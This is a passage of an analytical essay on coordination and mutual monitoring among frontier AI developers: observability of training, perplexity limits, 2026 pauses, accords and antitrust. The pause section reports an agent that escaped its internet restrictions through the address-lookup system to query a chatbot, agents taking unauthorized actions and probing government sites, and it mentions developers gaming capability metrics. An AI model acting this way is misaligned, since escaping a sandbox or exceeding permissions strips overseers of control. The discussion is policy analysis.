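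The record is biased, however, because it includes only the breaches that were discovered. Historians know about the Soviet biological weapons program because of an accident, several defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1978 the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success. Other agreements that seem to have held may also have been broken in secret.

Illegal cartels become known mainly when the authorities catch them, and the ones with scorecards, auditors and regular meetings leave the most evidence. Firms that only watch each other and hold back may leave none. The record may therefore overstate how much successful collusion depends on reports and compensation. It may also overstate how often restraint fails, since a price war or a secret weapons program attracts far more attention than years in which nothing happened. These biases affect the railroad cartel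 less, because it was legal and the press covered it both when it held and when it broke down.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, states accept treaty inspectors mainly where inspection reveals little of military value, and they may be more willing to comply in those cases anyway. The INF Treaty's good record in its first two decades therefore cannot show how well inspection would work where each side has more to hide.

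## What AI developers can see of one another

Nobody outside an AI company can count its training runs the way Albert Fink's staff could count rail cars in Chicago. Rivals can see and test a model as soon as it is released, but they learn about nearly everything before release only if the developer announces it, somebody leaks it or an outside evaluator reports it.

### Training starts and computing power

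In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date, and none will see the day when pretraining begins. Anthropic announced the delay on November 30, but its stock-market prospectus of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A rival that read the prospectus therefore knew five weeks earlier and had better evidence, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It still had no date that it could check. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

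Large data centers are hard to hide, but seeing one does not reveal what runs inside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much computing power they use for training, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited in Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*. Outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the very largest models could still have used more.

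A constant error would matter little to a rival that watched only for changes, because an estimate that is always double the true figure still doubles when the true figure does. A bigger problem is that computing power has become a poor guide to how fast a developer is advancing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, attributes much recent progress to better algorithms. Satellites and electricity meters cannot detect better algorithms, and inspectors who only counted chips could miss a developer that raced by improving them.

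As backslashN describes it, Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would let developers publish algorithmic discoveries because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. This safeguard could fail if frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, because clusters too small to be on the inspectors' list may then be large enough to use the discoveries.

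### Scores for released and unreleased models

Even a released model gives an imprecise signal. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an error range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost 7 points wide, or about six months of progress at that rate.

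Suppose a developer had agreed to advance at half the usual rate but raced instead. After six months, its best model would be 3.5 points above the agreed level, a difference too small to detect from a single score with that much error. The difference would reach 7 points after a year.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR's tasks could measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a test with a fixed computing budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Both errors make a fast developer look slower than it is, so they lead to missed deviations rather than false alarms, and missed deviations did less damage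 in the models of shared signals.

Public scores leave out unreleased models. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR, which could include newer, unreleased models, estimated 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The confidence interval for METR's figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so this difference alone could be due to chance. But the blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal scores also change the shape of the trend. Someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

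### How much of the research AI does

Rivals know even less about how much a developer's own models speed up its research, although this may determine how quickly a lead grows. Anthropic released some figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90% of it. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for this work went to safety, but a rival cannot tell from one week whether that share is rising or falling.

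Developers have trouble measuring how much AI speeds up their own research. METR (2026) reviewed a February report by Anthropic on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. By October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two. A competitor that heard only the employees' figure, perhaps from a new recruit, would badly overestimate Anthropic's pace.

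### From internal model to release

The best-documented delays all come from Anthropic:

| Model | When it existed internally | When outsiders learned of it or could use it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | in internal use before its announcement | announcement | at least 6 weeks |
| Mythos | February 2026 | release in June 2026 | about 4 months |
| "Model 2" | training finished in July 2026 | METR's report of November 5, still unreleased | 3 to 4 months |
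| "Model 3" | training finished in August or September | same report, still unreleased | 1 to 3 months |
| "Model 4" | training finished in September or October | same report, still unreleased | up to 2 months |

The six-week figure comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The four-month figure comes from a post by Amodei, cited by Tech Trenches, in which he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead by waiting. The three codenames appear in the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

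The lag that matters for restraint begins when a developer starts work on a model, not when training ends. It ends when rivals hear of the model, even if they cannot use it yet. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had been building its three unreleased models over the previous six months, so by November some of that work was about half a year old.

Rivals also learn little from a release about when the work took place. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report, but a rival cannot tell from the codenames whether either was one of the three. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic had still not released, so a rival that relied on releases would not have learned of it.

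### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could share before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

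log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorizing the text.

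OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

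Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they meet a predefined standard for understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set another limit. Pachocki named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

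The score is attractive to rivals trying to watch each other because a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, long before there is a product to release. It also remains usable after models have mastered the current benchmarks.

One objection is that scores from different companies are not comparable. Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. The units differ partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 40, but one company's system splits it into 40 tokens and the other's into 50, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi)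 mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in how text was divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

This seems fixable. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference in units, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily create a shared test set. The third party would need to keep the test secret because a developer under a limit wants its model to score badly, and if it knew the test, it could make the model bad at that text specifically.

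The objection that perplexity misses gains from reasoning is harder to answer. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful work and hardly changes the perplexity score. Kaplan compared the scores of four OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
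|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. thezvi notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A rival that had watched only this number would have thought OpenAI had made almost no progress.

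Pachocki acknowledges the gap, and the proposal allows for other measurements. Perplexity has also improved quickly in 2026, so it would have been a better guide then than in the previous three years. But Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Larsen and colleagues reply that an incomplete limit is better than none, as long as it does not displace other measures. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with further training, in which case a perplexity limit would come too late.

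A developer could also manipulate its score. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some of the actual text a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they would find it harder to judge a developer that began training its models to predict several tokens at once, because there may be good technical reasons to do so. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out any hidden ability.

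Without such auditors, gaming would do more damage than ordinary noise, because restraint can survive a signal that randomly misses half of all deviations but not one that a cheating developer can switch off.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit stopped them from using these in larger pretraining runs. A developer that broke the agreement could then advance very quickly. In Gan's terms, the response window would shrink during the pause even if nobody installed more chips. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, and would favor it more strongly if it also restrained algorithmic research.

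Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Auditors inside the companies would verify all three. These measures would detect the gains that perplexity misses, but a score taken after all training arrives later, so some of the early warning would be lost.

### Evaluators with inside access

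Even evaluators with eleven weeks of access could not measure a developer's pace precisely. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where it interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Its report, published a week later, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

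METR still saw more than a reader of Anthropic's publications could. It compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and Infobae writes that the redactions eliminated most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and might have shown other developers how to go faster. Coe and Vaynman described the same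 conflict in arms control, where an inspection that reassures a rival may also help that rival.

A rival may not need to see the evidence if it trusts the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for these assessments but accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies.

That page also shows that most outside evaluations give little warning. METR dates its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. The page lists only two broader risk assessments, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October. A developer could do its most sensitive work between such assessments, much as the operator in an inspection game can cheat safely after the last inspection.

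Anthropic plans to admit permanent evaluators from several organizations, who would close that gap. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also announced at least some form of embedded evaluators.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover models that a developer uses only internally. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

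If rivals could read such reports promptly, they would learn of a new model within weeks of its first use. But the reports are about risk, so a developer could describe its safeguards fully without revealing whether it had kept to an agreed pace. Regulators may also learn things that competitors do not. For example, Maheshwari and colleagues intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential submission.

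These duties may not cover some models. McCandlish warned that a law applying only above 10²⁶ training operations can miss capable models, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below that level. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. Amodei has gone further, proposing a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Such a law would give rivals notice of training starts only if companies had to publish the assessments in time.

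### The measured lags in the formula

With the example payoffs, the formula for fixed lags implies that mutual restraint can last only if e^(−rL) is at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 if a deviator keeps a lead that lets it earn 2 a period instead of 1.

The table applies this to three of the lags above. It is only an illustration, because the payoffs are invented and the lags come from a company that was not breaking an agreement. The discount rates assume that developers discount the future only because the race may end.

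| Lag (L) | r = 0.5 (two years left on average) | r = 1 (one year left) | r = 2 (six months left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Mythos Preview, internal use to announcement) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 4 months (Mythos, February to release) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 6 months (start of work on unreleased models to METR's report) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

If the race has two years left on average, all three lags are short enough, even if a lead lasts. With one year left, a six-month lag is too long if a lead lasts. With six months left, a six-month lag is too long whether or not a lead lasts, and a four-month lag is short enough only if a lead does not last. Fudenberg and Koh's model is similarly sensitive to the size of the danger. With the example values used earlier and an 18-month unit of time, a four-month lag is short enough at a hazard of 0.75 but not at 0.6.

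Real limits are probably tighter. If a rival needs two months to speed up its own development, a four-month lag becomes six. A rival that learned in November that Anthropic had finished a model in July would also have to work out whether this was faster than the agreed pace. A developer that meant to cheat would presumably hide its work for longer than one that had invited evaluators in.

Permanent evaluators could make a large difference late in a race. If they reported a breach within one month and the rival could respond within another month, the figure would be 0.72 even with six months left. That would be enough to sustain restraint whether or not a lead lasts.

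## Restraint among AI developers so far

A developer that holds back on condition that its rivals do too should slow down when it sees them slow down, and speed up again if it sees them racing. In 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies often described restraint as conditional in this way. But most of their companies' pauses followed incidents at the company that paused, and none openly depended on what a rival did.

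### Promises to slow down if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that they would slow down if others did. Anthropic stated the condition more exactly in June, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The promise requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody can verify a pause, but any conditional promise, sincere or not, requires nothing until its condition is met.

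In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The statement shows that many insiders see a coordination problem, but it does not show that their employers would slow down if that problem were solved.

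OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected a call for a pause in 2023. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he told staff in September 2026 that the company might adjust its pace, possibly together with other labs, though some might refuse. A few days later, Amodei published a three-step plan. Anthropic would take only the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The other two steps, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement, depended on others. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

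Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all supported the plan, but they did not all mean the same thing. Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would protect the public from misuse of new models but would not slow the race inside the companies. It would also lengthen the deployment lag, so rivals would see even less of each other's progress.

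Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, at least one leading developer is in something like a deadlock over a full pause, and better information about rivals would not bring about such a pause. Anthropic's June statement is compatible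 with either answer, because it covered only slowing down or pausing temporarily.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for rising limits on capability, which Pachocki wants to base partly on perplexity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the company was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This describes the problem of private monitoring from a participant's point of view. They did not propose a body to enforce the limits.

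### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

The companies' published safety frameworks also make some commitments depend on rivals, mostly by allowing a developer to do less if others do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then announce the change and remain more careful than the other developer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warns that whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It made its promise to delay dangerous development depend on whether it was in the lead.

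Each company judges for itself whether its condition holds. Outsiders can test the safeguards on a rival's released model, but they would probably not learn in time that a rival was using a dangerous model carelessly internally. The clauses also concern precautions more than speed, so a rival that raced with good safeguards would not trigger OpenAI's clause.

These rules contain part of a trigger strategy. They let a developer respond to a careless rival, but they do not require it to slow down when a rival does. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than a careless rival limits the damage if standards start to fall, but it also makes the response too mild to deter anyone.

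### Four slowdowns

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two slowdowns.

| Slowdown | Reason given | When outsiders knew | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model, Astra | mid-August | better monitoring, security and evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, several weeks after July | unauthorized actions by its agents | September 1 | its own changes to training |
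| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | an agent got around limits on internet access | start: about September 25; end: October 23 | a confirmed fix and further security tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | security and alignment of its next model | October 26, with more detail on November 30 | enough progress on security to satisfy Anthropic |

In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Four days before that announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies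 as publicly diverging.

Anthropic had also been holding back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on September 1 that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but OpenAI could not have learned of Anthropic's from any public source at the time. Anthropic's restraint looked like racing, and in models of private monitoring this kind of false alarm starts feuds. OpenAI did not retaliate, perhaps because it was slowing down for reasons of its own.

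OpenAI's second pause began with an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. On September 20, the agent found that it could still reach the internet through the system for looking up web addresses, and it used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the internet. OpenAI's conditions for resuming concerned only its own systems.

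The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, counted from the day OpenAI stopped the first run. OpenAI halted its other work later, so the pause in that work may have lasted only about six days.

Rivals also learned of the restart late. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, a rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought OpenAI's training was still paused. If that rival had paused its own training until OpenAI resumed, it would have restarted three weeks late. No rival seems to have paused in response.

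Safety incidents explain the first three slowdowns better than reciprocity does. Each followed an incident at the company that slowed down, and each company set its own conditions for resuming. Public pressure may also have contributed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, while lawmakers were urging AI labs to slow down.

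### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is harder to explain. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would take up almost half of that lead, though its smaller-scale research would recover some of the lost time.

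There are commercial explanations too. Much of the work protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic would have reason to protect them even if it did not care about the pace of AI. It also sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, so a reputation for caution was useful. However, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

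The delay did not depend on what rivals did, so in that respect it went further than the conditional promise made in June, but outsiders could not verify the delay.

A smaller measure gives a better idea of how much Anthropic's restraint depends on others. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. A developer that wants more restraint but fears falling behind might act this way, but so might one that loses little by waiting 14 days and doubts that the law will pass. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said whether anyone checks that it waits the 14 days.

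### Where rivals did respond

Developers have matched each other's disclosures more readily than each other's pauses. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same. After OpenAI published perplexity scores, Anthropic responded with its own within days. Rivals could see these public moves at once and match them without stopping any training.

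But companies may match each other in this way to compete for researchers rather than to reciprocate. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then take an interest in the same practices. A company that copies a rival's practices to hire good researchers doesn't need to threaten to drop them if the rival does.

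The matching has also been incomplete. thezvi writes that neither company has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because that access would expose valuable intellectual property.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The agreement is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

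The accord sets no limit on pace. It is also unconditional, since the companies commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, so rivals would learn nothing from even a thorough audit unless the company shared it. The accord names no penalty, so a company that broke it would risk mainly embarrassment.

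The signers did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they could come to use those meetings to exchange information. But the accord seems to have been a response to that summer's incidents and an alternative to regulation, rather than a deal on how fast to develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

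### Releases went on

AI developers kept introducing new models while calling for restraint. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, soon after its summer slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, the last on November 18. However, Anthropic delayed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

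The releases are weak evidence that the calls for restraint were empty, though critics treat them as proof. A model released in November reflects training decisions made months earlier, so if a developer had begun to train more slowly in September, its releases might not show it until well into 2027. The releases also don't break any promise by Amodei or Altman, since both said that progress would continue. They do show that no company gave up sales of a finished product to persuade its rivals to slow down. Anthropic came closest earlier in the year, when it held Mythos back for four months.

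The releases also affect what rivals expect of each other, because they are easy to see and look like racing. A developer that judged Google by its releases would have had little reason to think Google was holding back, whatever Hassabis had said at Davos.

### Do calls for restraint protect incumbents?

A more cynical explanation is that the leading companies want rules that will keep competitors out. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper copies of their drugs could never reach the market. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objects that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules, and that nobody has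 explained how to control the officials who would enforce them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition among a few lightly regulated companies could end very badly, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

One reply is that the companies mean what they say. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's founders were not faking their concern. But a company can still benefit from a proposal it makes sincerely.

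Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the waiting period would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. Small companies would therefore avoid most of the burden. It would fall on a company about to reach the frontier, which would usually have less money than the leaders.

How much the leaders gain also depends on the kind of limit. A speed limit that makes every developer advance at the same reduced rate keeps the leader ahead, while a ceiling that makes every developer stop at the same level of capability lets the others catch up. A company that only wanted to preserve its lead should therefore prefer a speed limit. Anthropic, which Karpf considers the leader, asks for a speed limit, and OpenAI asks for a ceiling. Each company's proposal fits its commercial interest, but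 that doesn't make either proposal wrong. Commercial interest explains Anthropic's decision to delay its own training less well, because a company seeking only to protect its position would have waited for a law that bound everyone.

### What antitrust law allows

In legal form, an agreement among rivals to slow down is an agreement to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause could be one of these. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's defense that competition on price would endanger the public.

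The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

- **Each company decides alone**, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because the companies have agreed on nothing.
- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor**, which tests models and tells companies when to pause. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
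- **The companies sign a formal agreement with one another.** This carries the greatest risk.

According to game theory, restraint between rivals depends on commitments, prompt notice of breaches, verification and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would help to prove an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

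The law may therefore explain part of the developers' conduct, just as the Sugar Institute's silence about quotas was partly due to its lawyer. A company that wanted to restrain itself in return for a rival's restraint would be wise to announce its own pause, give its own reasons and never mention a bargain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses fit this pattern. So the lack of openly conditional pauses is only weak evidence that developers do not want them.

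Legal caution may also limit what rivals learn about each other. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have feared closer scrutiny if they shared unreleased models.

Several steps could reduce the legal risk. Congress could extend a law that protects joint research to cover agreements to restrict output, which it now excludes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and they have opened an inquiry into doing so. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

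A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals would work this way, but Tech Trenches notes that the proposed speed limit still has no bill or sponsor. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because it could become a cover for ordinary collusion, and would allow only a narrow exemption with conditions to prevent that.
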